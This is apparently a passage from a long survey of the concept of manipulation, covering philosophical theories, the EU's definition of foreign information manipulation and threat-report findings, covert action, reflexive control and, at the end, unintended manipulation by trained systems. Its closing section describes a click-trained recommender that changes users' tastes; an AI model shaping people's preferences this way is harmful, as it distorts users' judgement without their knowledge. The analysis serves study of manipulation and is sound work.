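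But this standard depends heavily on what the influencer privately thinks. In Barnhill's draft, the father who makes Janice feel guilty about her holiday really objects to the cost, and talks about danger only because it works. In the version that Klenk uses, he actually thinks the trip is dangerous. If he also thinks her guilt is appropriate, he has not manipulated her under this standard, although he may have said the same things in both versions. Noggle himself points out that dozens of people may work on one political advertisement. Some may believe its message and others may not, and it is unclear whose opinion should count. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent. Her draft definition referred to the manipulator's ideals, but the published one mentions ideals without saying whose.

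### Pressure

Trickery accounts have the most difficulty with nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which need not involve a trick. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he should take it, but he agrees because he feels intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with her. Refusing would have been awkward, but not overwhelmingly difficult. They classed such cases, which lie between rational persuasion and coercion, as manipulation.

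Joel Feinberg similarly placed manipulation on a "spectrum of force" that runs from compulsion, through coercion, to simple requests. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver proposed that manipulative pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that we could not reasonably expect any rational person to resist them.

The guilt trip is a clear case of manipulation on this view, because your friend makes refusing more and more unpleasant but still leaves you an acceptable alternative. But Iago puts no comparable pressure on Othello, and someone who mentions his preferred option first, knowing that the order affects people's choices, puts no pressure on anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most of these writers therefore claim only that non-coercive pressure is sufficient for manipulation, not that it is necessary.

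Even that claim is doubtful. Barnhill imagines that you and a stranger grab the same coat at a clearance sale. He glares at you and says, "Let it go, or you'll be sorry!" You don't believe he will hurt you, but you let go. The stranger has used pressure that falls short of coercion, yet Barnhill calls this intimidation rather than manipulation. She follows Goodin's suggestion that a manipulator undermines resistance rather than simply overcoming it.

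The same words can also persuade, manipulate or coerce. Cohen considers the sentence "If you don't accept that job offer, I will leave you!" It could be a fair warning about the consequences of a choice, a manipulative way of applying pressure, or an outright threat. Which it is depends on how the two people understand each other.

### Attempts to join trickery and pressure

The simplest way to cover both trickery and pressure is to join them with "or". Joel Rudinow did roughly this in 1978, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on manipulation. He began with the idea that manipulators use deception or pressure, or play on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only when it targets a supposed weakness, so he shortened the definition to deception or playing on a supposed weakness. In one of his examples, a husband is about to leave for his weekly poker game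 when his wife sets out to seduce him. He accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying home, and she admits it at once. She has not deceived him, but she is counting on a desire that he will find hard to resist.

A definition that counts both trickery and pressure as manipulation covers more cases than either alone, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for both. It may also do little to help someone prevent manipulation. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) makes this point about longer lists of criteria, which may include covertness, harm and loss of autonomy. Making an influence more transparent may conflict with preventing harm, and the list doesn't show a designer which matters more.

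Patricia Greenspan thought that manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception. This is true of many real cases, such as when someone using peer pressure also exaggerates how much the target's friends will disapprove. But teenagers can press a friend to smoke without misleading him about anything, and misdirection like a conjuror's can work without any pressure. If these are both manipulation, then manipulation doesn't have to combine pressure with deception.

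Marcia Baron looked for the common element in the manipulator's character. She described manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, when and for what ends people try to influence others. The opposite failing is to influence others too little, as when a host lets a drunken guest drive home. Her account covers both Iago and the nagging teenager, but it also covers people who coerce others or who keep offering sound arguments after being asked to stop.

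Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) gives the most developed answer, which is that all ordinary manipulation induces a mistake. Trickery leads the target to adopt a faulty mental state. Pressure exploits weakness of will, which philosophers call akrasia: the target does something other than what she has most reason to do by her own lights. Noggle's argument about pressure, as Cohen reconstructs it, is roughly as follows:

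1. If Irving wants Tonya to do something she would rather not do, he can offer a reward for doing it or impose a cost for refusing.
2. A large enough reward would make it her best option, and a large enough cost would make it her least bad one. In either case it would be rational for her to give in.
3. Manipulative pressure is weaker than this, so refusing is still the better choice.
4. If the pressure works, it is because Tonya reacts to it out of proportion to its real size and chooses the lesser good.

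On this account, whether Guilt trip counts as manipulation depends on why you gave in. If you knew that doing the favour would be worse for you than a few more days of your friend's sulking, but gave in because you could not face another evening of sulking, you made a mistake and he manipulated you. If you correctly judged that the favour was less bad than the sulking, you made no mistake, and he apparently did not manipulate you, even though he behaved in the same way.

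Cohen uses the family camping trip to attack the third step. Once the children have cheered, the reluctant parent may be right that going is better than disappointing them. The pressure was strong enough to make giving in sensible, but it was not coercion, and Cohen thinks it was plainly manipulative. He also imagines pestering an indecisive friend until she shouts that she will take the option everyone, including her, can see is best. She gives in to pressure but does not choose the lesser good.

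Noggle could reply that the parent who called out to the children manipulated the situation, not the other parent, but that reply would not cover the case of the indecisive friend. Cohen also doubts, more generally, that yielding more than a strict calculation would recommend is always a mistake. Living with other people requires some readiness to give way, partly because they may see things that we miss. Noggle is probably right about many people who give in to nagging and regret it, but weakness of will does not seem to explain every case. In *Manipulation*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, with commentaries by four others to follow in March 2027.

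### Doing without a definition

Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that manipulation has no definition because the concept is "combinatorially vague". She listed features associated with it, including shrewdness, indirect means, ulterior motives, deceptiveness, playing on non-rational impulses and making it awkward to say no. She thought that no single feature is necessary or sufficient, and that there is no sharp line between the combinations that amount to manipulation and those that do not. Barnhill found this view tempting, though she offered a definition of her own. The view can be unsatisfying because it is hard to imagine a counterexample that would refute it.

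Cohen has developed the idea further. He starts from a metaphor, that of operating a person as if she were a machine, and *Manipulation* (Cohen, 2025) adds ten criteria that make the metaphor more or less apt. They concern:

- the kind of intention behind the influence, and its intensity
- whether the influencer gets into the target's head, exploits a psychological vulnerability, or bypasses or subverts her rational control
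- how far the influence is from being transparent, and what effect it has on the target
- whether the influencer acts for his own sake, and whether he makes the target a pawn in a larger plan
- how little we would expect such influence in the situation.

Cases of manipulation share a family resemblance, but no single feature is common to them all. The more criteria a case meets, the more typical it is. Amplified truth is close to typical, because the state hides what it is doing, serves its own interests and uses readers as pawns in a plan they have no reason to expect. Surgeon's frame is less typical. The surgeon exploits a bias without telling the patient, but he acts for her sake, and people expect surgeons to guide their decisions.

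This explains why people agree about Iago and argue about the surgeon, but not how to settle the argument. Cohen thinks we recognise manipulation by a kind of perception that determines which combinations of criteria qualify, and he accepts that reasonable people will sometimes disagree. That may accurately describe how we use the word, but it would be little help to a company that wanted to know in advance whether its advertisement was manipulative.

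Other philosophers think we can often manage without a definition, so they are less concerned with whether one exists. Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics we should identify the feature that prompted the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Gibert thinks we can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. Sunstein is sceptical of any single definition but proposes a legal right against some forms of manipulation, for which he thinks an approximate definition is enough.

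One test case in Sunstein's *Manipulation* is a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" and leaves out $90 in compulsory fees. A regulator can require hotels to advertise the full price even if people disagree about whether this is manipulation, deception or both. The pragmatic approach works well here because we already know what is wrong. It is less useful when people feel that something is wrong with an influence but cannot say what, which is when they are most likely to use the word "manipulation".

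### Is manipulation wrong by definition?

Wood objects to building wrongness into the meaning of "manipulation", and compares this to defining "murder" as wrongful homicide. Under that definition, we must already have decided that a killing was wrong before we can call it murder. Sunstein also rejects the comparison between "manipulative" and words such as "cruel", which carry a judgement, because manipulating a husband or wife into avoiding a serious health risk can be good.

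A definition can still explain the word's critical tone. Defining manipulation as trickery connects it with something we have independent reasons to dislike, without making it wrong by definition. Similarly, on Noggle's mistake account, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. One worry about this account is that people who discover they were manipulated often feel violated, rather than merely regretting a mistake.

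Cohen thinks the critical tone is misleading. He describes an ordinary morning in which a parent tells a small daughter that dressing quickly will prove she is grown up, exaggerates the reason for being late to a sensitive colleague, and gives a grouchy landlord a big smile to stay on his good side. Cohen counts all of this "social lubricant" as manipulation, and thinks manipulation seems bad only because we picture extreme examples.

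Whether manipulation is typically bad depends on how many of these harmless cases we count as manipulation. Cohen says that smiling at a clerk is not normally manipulative, so it is not obvious why smiling at the landlord should be. And if he is right that there is no clear boundary between manipulation and other influence, it is hard to say what a typical case is.

Cohen observes that some manipulation involves no deception and some involves no exploitation. This is not enough to show that there is nothing wrong with manipulation as such, because every case might have some objectionable feature, even if that feature differs from case to case.

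Gibert's "Reductive View" is that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. This is plausible for Surgeon's frame if the patient has a right to choose her treatment based on a fair presentation of the facts. It is harder to apply to Guilt trip, because you may not have a right to be free of a friend's sulking. Gibert could say that the friend did nothing wrong, or that friends do have a right like this. But if she introduced a new right whenever an example required one, her theory would explain very little.

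In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, Parmer replies to Gibert with the idea that an act can be "wrong by default" but allow exemptions. A playwright seems to have such an exemption, as does a footballer who feints left before running right, because misleading opponents is part of the game. If manipulation is wrong by default, harmless examples do not show that its wrongness must come from violating some other right.

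### Changing the situation instead of the mind

All these accounts are mainly about influence on a person's mind, but people also use the word "manipulation" for leaving someone with no workable alternative. In an example from Rudinow, Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him after a fight with his wife. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overcrowded. Smith announces that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later he returns with the police, who have talked him down and want the clinic to keep him overnight, and the officer gives in. Smith tricked the police into believing that he was suicidal. The officer knew exactly what Smith was doing but had no workable alternative to admitting him.

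Noggle calls what Smith did to the police psychological manipulation, and what he did to the officer situational manipulation. The political scientist William Riker had already coined the word "heresthetic" for situational tactics in politics, which he described as "structuring the world so you can win". One of his examples was a flying club chairman who arranged a series of votes so that the club would lease the planes he preferred.

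Suppose, for example, that three members are choosing between planes A, B and C. Ann ranks them A, B, C; Bill ranks them B, C, A; and Carol ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If everyone votes sincerely, the chairman can decide the outcome by choosing the order of the votes, without changing anyone's mind. If he wants C, he can put A against B, which A wins, and then A against C, which C wins. If he wants A, he can start with B against C instead.

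Riker saw nothing wrong with this. When the result depends on the order of voting, the group has no single preference for the chairman to thwart. No order is neutral either, so Riker thought it odd to expect the chairman to choose one that harmed his own side. Noggle finds this argument less persuasive when Riker applies it to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral boundaries for political advantage. Even if no map is uniquely correct, one that deprives a group of voters of representation is worse than one that gives them seats roughly in proportion to their numbers.

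Gerrymandering also differs from what Smith did because it changes the outcome without changing anyone's decision. Noggle compares psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap. A trick gets someone to choose one option while the others remain open, whereas a trap closes options. Traps often need tricks to hide them, so it can be hard to tell whether we object to the new electoral map or to the politicians' pretence that it is impartial. If we would object just as much to an openly partisan map, the pretence cannot be the whole problem.

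The line between the two kinds is not always clear. Mills proposed distinguishing changes to the external features of a choice from changes inside the person choosing. By this test, a friend's threat to end the friendship looks situational, because it removes the option of refusing him and keeping him as a friend. But the threat seems at least as direct an attack on the mind as Iago's handkerchief, which is itself an object that he leaves for Othello to see.

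Barnhill's draft distinguishes manipulating a person from manipulating a situation by the quality of the target's response. Someone who gets a faulty response has manipulated a person, even if he did it by moving a handkerchief. Someone who changes the circumstances so that the response he wants is also the right one has manipulated a situation, as in the camping trip. By this test, the foreign state in Amplified truth manipulates its readers as well as their surroundings. It changes what they see on their screens, but it succeeds only if they mistake its hundreds of fake accounts for fellow citizens.

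## Security studies: coordinated behaviour by a foreign actor

Security analysts can see the fake accounts spreading a story, when those accounts posted and which websites they linked to. But analysts rarely know what a reader believed before seeing the story, or whether it changed her mind. Security definitions of manipulation therefore describe the conduct of whoever runs an operation, and do not require that anyone's reasoning went wrong. The European Union's definition of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is a useful example because the diplomats who proposed it explained each of its parts.

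### The EU's definition

In its 2021 paper, the European External Action Service (EEAS) defined foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that harms or could harm "values, procedures and political processes". The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated. The actors can be states or other groups, including their proxies at home or abroad. No single element is enough to make behaviour illegitimate under this definition.

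FIMI is "mostly non-illegal" because it exploits a legal grey zone. The law clearly forbids terrorist content, but pretending online to be a worried pensioner is usually not a crime. "Mostly" allows for operations that accompany crimes, as when hackers steal documents and someone then publicises them. Hénin's *FIMI* (2023), a paper from the research group EU DisinfoLab, points out that existing law is therefore a poor tool against FIMI, which puts pressure on legislators to write new rules.

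The phrase "pattern of behaviour" moves attention from what people publish to how they operate. Hénin thinks this choice was partly political. EU institutions find it awkward to judge content, because so much of it concerns politics, and governments with different outlooks could more easily agree on a clinical description of methods.

The values are those in Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which include democracy, equality, the rule of law and the rights of minorities. An operation only needs the potential to damage one of them. The EEAS therefore wanted analysts to assess how intensely an operation threatens these values, and with what aim.

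The EEAS defines the activity as "manipulative in character" but does not explain what manipulation is. In the accompanying text, it contrasts manipulation with "organic and authentic patterns of behaviour", without defining "organic" or "authentic". Its examples of manipulation include spreading falsehoods and censoring critics, as well as fake accounts, forged letters and harassment. In its view, all of these manipulate the information environment, meaning the sources, channels and signals from which a public forms its picture of events and of public opinion.

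Philosophers usually have in mind one person manipulating another, as Iago manipulates Othello. A state that engages in foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) manipulates an environment that millions of people share. This is closer to Noggle's situational manipulation, although fake accounts change people's evidence rather than their options.

Censorship and harassment fit the philosophical accounts least well. A government that frightens an exiled journalist into silence has not tricked her, and many philosophers would call this intimidation or coercion. But her readers lose a source and may conclude from the silence that nobody objects to the government. The EEAS (2026), in its fourth report on FIMI threats, calls this practice "transnational information suppression" and counts surveillance that leads people to censor themselves as part of it.

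The EEAS applied "coordinated" mainly to methods that work together, rather than to several people acting together. It also meant that a state can use different parts of its apparatus at once, such as officials, state-funded media and organisations it controls.

The word "foreign" is in the name of the concept but not in its definition. The explanation restricts FIMI to foreign governments and foreign non-state actors. They may act through bodies they publicly own or finance, or through proxies they secretly fund and control.

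### Inferring intent from methods

The EEAS described proving intent as a key challenge, since investigators seldom see the orders behind an operation. They try to infer intent from tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the recurring methods by which analysts describe and recognise an adversary. Analysts borrowed the idea from cybersecurity. A tactic is an operational goal, such as making a claim look credible. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as copying the design of a well-known newspaper or taking over an account people already trust. A procedure is a particular combination of techniques across the stages of an operation.

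Operation Overload, which the EEAS considers aligned with Russia, uses a two-step procedure to spread fake videos. One set of accounts, the "seeders", publishes a video as an original post, and a second set, the "amplifiers", reshares it. Many of the videos impersonate real organisations. The EEAS estimates that the operation produced more than 700 videos in 2025.

The inference from methods to intent goes roughly as follows:

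1. Most techniques have innocent uses, so one technique on its own shows little.
2. Some combinations of techniques are hard to explain innocently.
3. If the same combination occurs again and again, coincidence becomes still less likely.
4. So someone probably planned the activity in order to manipulate the information environment.

Coordination helps distinguish manipulation from ordinary communication, because both can use the same techniques. In its first threat report, the EEAS (2023) analysed 100 incidents from late 2022 and recorded 308 uses of 72 techniques. The two most common were making images and making videos, and the list also included using hashtags and posting on several platforms. Charities also do these things. But if several hundred new accounts with stolen photographs post the same link within a few minutes, and do so again the next week with another link, it is very unlikely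 that they all have an innocent explanation, even though any one of them might.

The argument is better at showing that someone planned an activity than at showing why. A firm that sells fake followers and a foreign ministry could use the same methods for different ends. The first report therefore assigned each incident a "presumed objective". It classified 42% of the Russian incidents as attempts to distract attention or shift blame, and 35% as attempts to distort how people saw an event. These classifications are the analysts' interpretations of the methods and messages, so they aren't independent evidence of what the planners wanted.

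Inferring intention from TTPs also risks circularity, because the glossaries of the first and fourth reports define TTPs as patterns of behaviour that actors use "with the intention to deceive". If an analyst has to know the intention before she can call something a TTP, she can't use the TTP to discover the intention. To avoid this, she would have to describe the techniques neutrally before asking whether the combination suggests a plan.

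Repeated methods can also help identify who is responsible. An actor who finds a combination that works cheaply is likely to use it again, which gives investigators what the EEAS calls a "behavioural fingerprint". But the fourth report describes a single network of fake accounts on X that promoted both Operation Overload and Spamouflage, an operation the EEAS considers aligned with China. The EEAS inferred that the network was for hire. If so, two states can leave the same fingerprint by hiring the same contractor.

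### Why a true story can count

In its first report on foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), the European External Action Service (EEAS) said that FIMI is narrower than disinformation because it excludes domestic sources, but broader because the information need not be false or misleading. The deciding criterion is "deceptive or manipulative behaviour". The report's example is a network of fake accounts that makes a view seem more widely held than it is.

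That closely matches Amplified truth, in which a foreign state spreads a true story through hundreds of fake accounts. The state acts intentionally, and the operation is inauthentic and coordinated because it combines invented identities with simultaneous posting. Whether it threatens political processes depends on the story, but one about an election or a war clearly could.

The story is true, but readers still come to believe, falsely, that many unconnected citizens care about it. Three hundred posts would be some evidence of that if they were independent, but when they all come from one office, they show only that office's view.

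Small changes to the case affect whether it counts as FIMI. If the state's embassy posts the story once under its own name, this is ordinary public diplomacy, and Hénin says routine diplomatic influence alone is not FIMI. If real citizens share the embassy's post because it interests them, their behaviour is organic. If a domestic party runs the fake accounts, the operation is not FIMI, even though readers come to the same false belief.

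None of the other four cases counts. Guilt trip and Surgeon's frame are private dealings with no foreign actor and no effect on public debate. In Drifting feed, a recommender may change what a whole public sees, but nobody intends the change. Honest plea is an open argument to one overseer. Not all of these omissions are mistakes, since an agency that protects elections has little reason to care about how friends treat each other. But they do show that the EU's definition can't serve as a general account of manipulation.

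### What the EU found in 2025

The fourth threat report, which the EEAS published in March 2026, keeps the 2021 definition almost word for word. The EEAS detected 540 incidents in 2025, involving about 10,500 websites and social media channels. Ukraine was a target in 112 of them, France in 107, Moldova in 94 and Germany in 71.

The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China, and left 65% unattributed. It included the unattributed incidents because they showed signs of coordination with channels it had already linked to one of the two states. In most cases, then, analysts inferred from patterns and associations that the actor was foreign, much as they inferred intent.

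Analysts found signs of AI use in 147 incidents, or 27%, up from 41 in 2024. Operators used AI to write and translate articles, clone voices and make videos that impersonated real people. Much of this material was of poor quality, and the EEAS thought operators cared more about keeping up a constant flow of it than about persuading any particular audience.

These figures cover only activity that the EEAS looked for and could detect. It calls its data a selective sample and does not monitor every region or language. For example, 88% of the recorded activity was on X. The EEAS attributes this partly to the networks of fake accounts there, but also to researchers being able to get data from X more easily than from most other large platforms.

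### Covert action

Governments had names for secret influence abroad long before the EU coined "FIMI". The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as government activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" when the government intends that its role will not be apparent or publicly acknowledged. The definition excludes activities such as intelligence gathering, traditional diplomacy and traditional military operations.

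*Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a guide for members of Congress, distinguishes covert action, which conceals the sponsor, from clandestine activity, which typically conceals the operation itself. A spy who copies a document, for instance, hopes that nobody will ever know it was copied, whereas a covert action usually has a visible effect, such as a change of government. DeVine's example of covert action is the overthrow of Iran's elected government in 1953, which President Eisenhower authorised the Central Intelligence Agency to orchestrate.

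Covert action is a much broader concept than manipulation. Secretly arming rebels is covert action even if nobody's beliefs change, and so is secretly paying for a newspaper that prints only accurate news. The concept is also narrower in one way, because its legal definition depends partly on which part of the government acts. DeVine explains that the armed forces can carry out similar operations that the Department of Defense classes as traditional military activities and therefore reports to different committees.

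If the United States were the state in Amplified truth, its operation would probably be a covert action, since readers would see the posts without knowing that the government was behind them. But the American definition would not explain why this was deceptive, because it doesn't depend on what the fake accounts lead readers to believe.

### Reflexive control

Soviet military theorists studied how to get an opponent to choose what you want, a problem closer to the one that interests philosophers. They called their method reflexive control. Thomas (2004) defines it as giving a partner or an opponent "specially prepared information" that inclines him to voluntarily make a decision the initiator has chosen in advance.

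The initiator first builds a model of how the opponent makes decisions: what he fears, which sources he trusts and which rules he follows. The initiator then works out what information would lead him to the desired decision, and arranges for him to receive it. Suppose a general wants an enemy commander to move his reserves north, away from where she plans to attack. She knows that he trusts intercepted radio messages and worries about a northern bridge, so she has her officers discuss the bridge on a channel he can hear. He reasons sensibly from what he hears and moves his reserves north.

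The general's plan relies on the commander's reason rather than bypassing it, and would fail against someone who made decisions by tossing a coin. Reflexive control therefore fits Renzo's claim that manipulators use their targets' reason. It also fits Whitfield's definition, because the general tries to make the commander do something other than what she takes his will to be, and hides her intention.

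The information doesn't have to be false. The military news site SOFREP quotes Vladimir Lefebvre, a theorist of reflexive control, as writing in 1984 that "sometimes it is necessary to send him true information". If the general really had troops near the bridge, she could let the enemy see them. King's master's thesis, *Reflexive Control and Disinformation in Putin's Wars*, also counts both selecting what an opponent receives and feeding him disinformation as reflexive control. Such selection resembles what Breakey calls rational manipulation, in which a persuader leaves out a truth that might change the other person's mind.

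Reflexive control differs from FIMI mainly in that it targets a particular decision, and so requires a theory of the person who will make it. People running three hundred fake accounts may have no such theory, and can succeed by changing a public's general impression of itself. The two can overlap. A state might use fake accounts to convince a foreign minister that voters will not tolerate another year of sanctions, hoping she will lift them.

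### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Social media companies needed a rule they could apply without deciding which political claims were true. Hénin notes that the EU's focus on conduct mirrors the companies' efforts against "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", a term used in Meta's policies. The EEAS defines this as organised and deliberate efforts to mislead audiences using multiple fake or inauthentic accounts, generally in networks that conceal their nature.

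This concept covers more actors than FIMI but fewer methods. It requires neither a foreign actor nor a threat to political values, so a company that invented hundreds of satisfied customers to sell diet pills would meet the EEAS's description of it. A forged letter or a threat to a journalist would not, unless a network of fake accounts was also involved.

Two cases from the fourth report combine these concepts. In September 2025, TikTok disrupted more than 13,000 inauthentic accounts that attacked the government and promoted the opposition around the Moldovan elections. The same year, Meta acted against two campaigns in Africa in which locally hired people had probably worked for Russia-based actors. The likely sponsors were therefore foreign, even though the people hired were from the countries they were trying to influence.

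### Does the sponsor have to be hidden?

A covert action by definition has a hidden sponsor. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour instead requires people to hide that the accounts are fake or that the same people run them. A political party could campaign openly under its own name and still secretly use fake accounts to inflate its apparent support. Reflexive control depends mainly on the target not recognising the purpose of the information. SOFREP quotes a passage from Chotikul's *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (1986) that combines influencing an opponent's perceptions, goals or doctrine with hiding that influence from him. An enemy commander may know exactly whose radio messages he is hearing, as long as he doesn't suspect that his opponent wants him to hear them.

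The 2021 definition of FIMI includes actors with public links to a foreign government, so the sponsor need not be hidden. The first threat report focused on open activity and on operations that investigators had already traced to Russia or China. Official Russian actors took part in 88 of its 100 incidents, and diplomatic accounts were the most common means of delivering content. That figure doesn't measure how often states act openly, because the EEAS selected incidents in which known state channels played a significant role.

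In the fourth report, by contrast, the EEAS classed 90.5% of the 3,000 channels that appeared most often as covert and only 9.5% as openly official or state-controlled. One group of about twelve websites, for instance, looked independent but used AI to reword articles from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. But most of the covert channels, 86% of the total, were "state-aligned", and the EEAS had not attributed them to any state. Calling them covert assumes that they have a sponsor to hide. Some may belong to people who sincerely agree with Moscow and repeatedly share the same material.

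Hidden sponsors are therefore common in FIMI but not a condition of it. A weaker condition might be that something has to deceive the audience. Both threat reports define a FIMI incident as an action carried out "with the intent to deceive". An embassy that publishes a forged document under its own name can meet this condition, since it hides the forgery but not the sponsor.

Even this weaker condition doesn't fit everything that the EEAS wants to include. A state can threaten a critic openly, and may want the threat to be widely known so that other critics take note. This may still deceive the wider public if they never learn of the threat and mistake frightened silence for agreement. But if the threat is famous, people can work out why the critics are quiet, and the state has damaged public debate without deceiving anybody. The EEAS could either drop intent to deceive from its glossary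 or stop calling such cases information manipulation. The first option seems better, because silencing critics distorts what the public hears.

### What is authentic behaviour?

The EU's definition depends heavily on the contrast between manipulation and authentic behaviour, but the EEAS never defines "authentic", which is a serious gap. Suppose a trade union gives ten thousand members the same letter to send to parliament. The members are real and agree with the letter, but the response is neither spontaneous nor independent. Paid influencers are hard to classify for a different reason. Storm-1516, another operation that the EEAS considers aligned with Russia, increasingly spreads its stories through people it has under contract. They are real people with real followers, and some may believe what they say.

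A defender of the definition could answer that behaviour is inauthentic when it misrepresents who is speaking or why. The union members truthfully present themselves as people who support the letter. In 2021, by contrast, a marketing company asked influencers to present allegations against Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine as their own opinion and not to disclose the payment. Doing so would have misled their followers about why they were speaking. Several refused and made the request public.

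This answer works well for fake accounts, forgeries and hidden payments, but not for open harassment, which misrepresents nobody. Analysts could instead rely on a catalogue of methods such as DISARM, an open-source list of more than a hundred techniques, which the EEAS uses to classify incidents. A shared catalogue makes analysts more likely to describe an incident in the same way. But because it includes hashtags as well as forged documents, they can't use it to determine which behaviour is authentic.

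### Why only foreigners?

A domestic party that runs three hundred fake accounts deceives readers in the same way as a foreign ministry that does the same. The EEAS says in its first report that the same analytical framework would work for domestic operations, and that analysts need to consider both foreign and domestic operations because the two often intersect.

The service leaves out domestic operations because its mandate is foreign affairs, but that doesn't justify excluding them from the concept. A better defence is that citizens and their parties are entitled to compete for power in their own country, while foreign governments are not. That would give people a reason to object to a foreign operation even if it used no deception. But it is a reason to call the operation interference, and has no bearing on whether the operation is manipulative. FIMI stands for "foreign information manipulation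 and interference", and "foreign" seems to belong with "interference".

It is often hard to tell which operations are foreign. Hénin describes a "domestication" of influence operations, in which states work through local people who know the culture and are harder to trace. Ideally for the state, its ties to them are so loose that these proxies simply go on saying what suits it, and at some point such a proxy is just a citizen whose opinions a foreign government likes.

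Critics also complain that the EU applies the concept to too few foreign actors. The EEAS says on its website that it focuses in particular on Russia and China. Hénin warned in 2023 that this left out large grey areas, including private companies that sell disinformation to any client. Compossible's *The Shadow FIMI OSINT Report* (2026), a polemical reply to the fourth threat report, uses the EU's own methods to accuse American, Israeli and allied networks of interfering in European democracy. Euronews' *EU diplomatic arm under fire for bowing to US over disinformation* (October 2026) reported criticism of the EEAS for giving in to American pressure over a conference on disinformation.

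The definition's wording allows the EEAS to name other states, so its selective use is a fault in how the EEAS applies it. This selectivity still weakens the EEAS's claim to judge behaviour rather than actors, because a method that starts from known Russian and Chinese channels and looks for others that behave like them will mostly find more Russian and Chinese channels.

### States that do it themselves

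American law defines covert action and also sets out how a president may authorise it. The president must find in writing that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, and must normally inform the intelligence committees of Congress before it begins. Although the law allows covert influence abroad, another clause of the U.S. Code forbids covert action intended to influence American politics, public opinion or media.

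A government that runs such operations may be hypocritical when it condemns FIMI, but that does not show that the concept is mistaken. The government can also argue that its own operations differ because elected politicians supervise them. That difference is real only for the country's own citizens, because the people the operations target did not elect those politicians.

A defender might instead appeal to the part of the definition about values, and argue that a democracy using fake accounts to help dissidents in a dictatorship is promoting the values in Article 2 and so is not engaged in FIMI. This would make the label depend on whose cause we favour. The argument also ignores the definition's reference to political processes, which secret foreign campaigning can disrupt even for a good cause. It would be clearer to say that the democracy is manipulating the information environment and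 then ask whether it is justified, just as most philosophers separate what manipulation is from when it is wrong.

### Patterns without proof of influence

Analysts can establish that an operation meets every part of the definition without showing that it influenced anyone. The fourth report found that most of the long-running operations it tracked failed to attract meaningful attention from real users. Doppelgänger, which imitates established news outlets such as *Der Spiegel*, had inflated its view counts without winning genuine engagement. Only Storm-1516 entered authentic public debate, and its content drew between 5,000 and 4 million views. Those views show only that people saw the material, and Hénin points out that a hoax can go viral and have little or no effect offline.

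The EEAS has a good reason not to require proof of influence. It treats an operation as a chain of steps, from planning to publication, and wants to break the chain as early as possible. If it had to wait for evidence that voters had changed their minds, it would always act too late. Whitfield's definition counts attempts for a similar reason, and we usually still call a failed fraud a fraud. The EEAS also uses a framework by the researcher James Pamment, in which analysts record an operation's behaviour separately from its effect. They can judge the effect by the operation's reach beyond its original audience, the engagement it attracts or the harm it causes offline.

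This justifies calling a failed operation manipulation and may justify removing the accounts, but it doesn't justify using the number of incidents to measure danger. The 540 incidents of 2025 are attempts, and we can learn little from their number about how many people changed their beliefs or behaviour as a result.

Counts of views and shares might also miss some harm. The EEAS worries that a constant stream of fabricated material wears away trust in sources generally. If so, an operation could damage public debate even if nobody believed its stories, because people who had learned to expect fake stories might start to dismiss real ones. To test this, researchers would have to compare how much people trust genuine sources with and without exposure to the operations. The threat reports' data on channels and posts don't allow that comparison.

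## Manipulation without intention: incentives in trained systems

Security analysts infer a state's intentions from the methods it repeats. In the Drifting feed case, a recommender trained on clicks changes its users' tastes, but there is no plan to infer, so this is not manipulation under definitions that require intention. Alignment researchers want a definition that covers what trained systems do to people, whether or not anyone planned it.

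### People who do not mean to manipulate

Requiring an intention keeps accidental influence out of the definition. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, describes Alice, who spends an evening looking at photographs of her friends at parties and feels dissatisfied with her own life. Her friend Brandon happens to message her then about a concert, and she agrees to go. Her mood may have distorted her decision, but Brandon didn't know about it and has not manipulated her.

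A definition of manipulation may be able to exclude accidents without requiring intention. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, limits its discussion to influence that is not accidental, which leaves open whether something other than intention can make influence non-accidental.

Intending to influence someone is also different from intending to manipulate her. Marcia Baron argued in 2014 that a manipulator need not be aware of any intention to manipulate. As Carroll and colleagues summarise her view, it is enough that he intends some aim and is reckless about how he achieves it. The friend in Guilt trip may think he is only showing his disappointment. On Baron's view he can still be manipulating you if he wants the favour and does not care how his sulking affects your judgement.

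In Kate Manne's example from the same year, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who pay her less attention than she would like. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan manipulates them without consciously intending to. One reply is that Joan has an unconscious intention, which Baron's account allows. We could test this by asking whether she would still give such lavish presents if her relatives felt grateful but not guilty. If she wouldn't, their guilt helps explain her generosity, whatever she believes about her motives.

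Klenk defines manipulation by this kind of disregard. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, without caring whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they have to do so. The car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride would have done so whether or not it showed her any reason to buy the car. Klenk first called this carelessness. *Rethinking Manipulation* renames it indifference, because "careless" suggested laziness, while many manipulators plan with great care.

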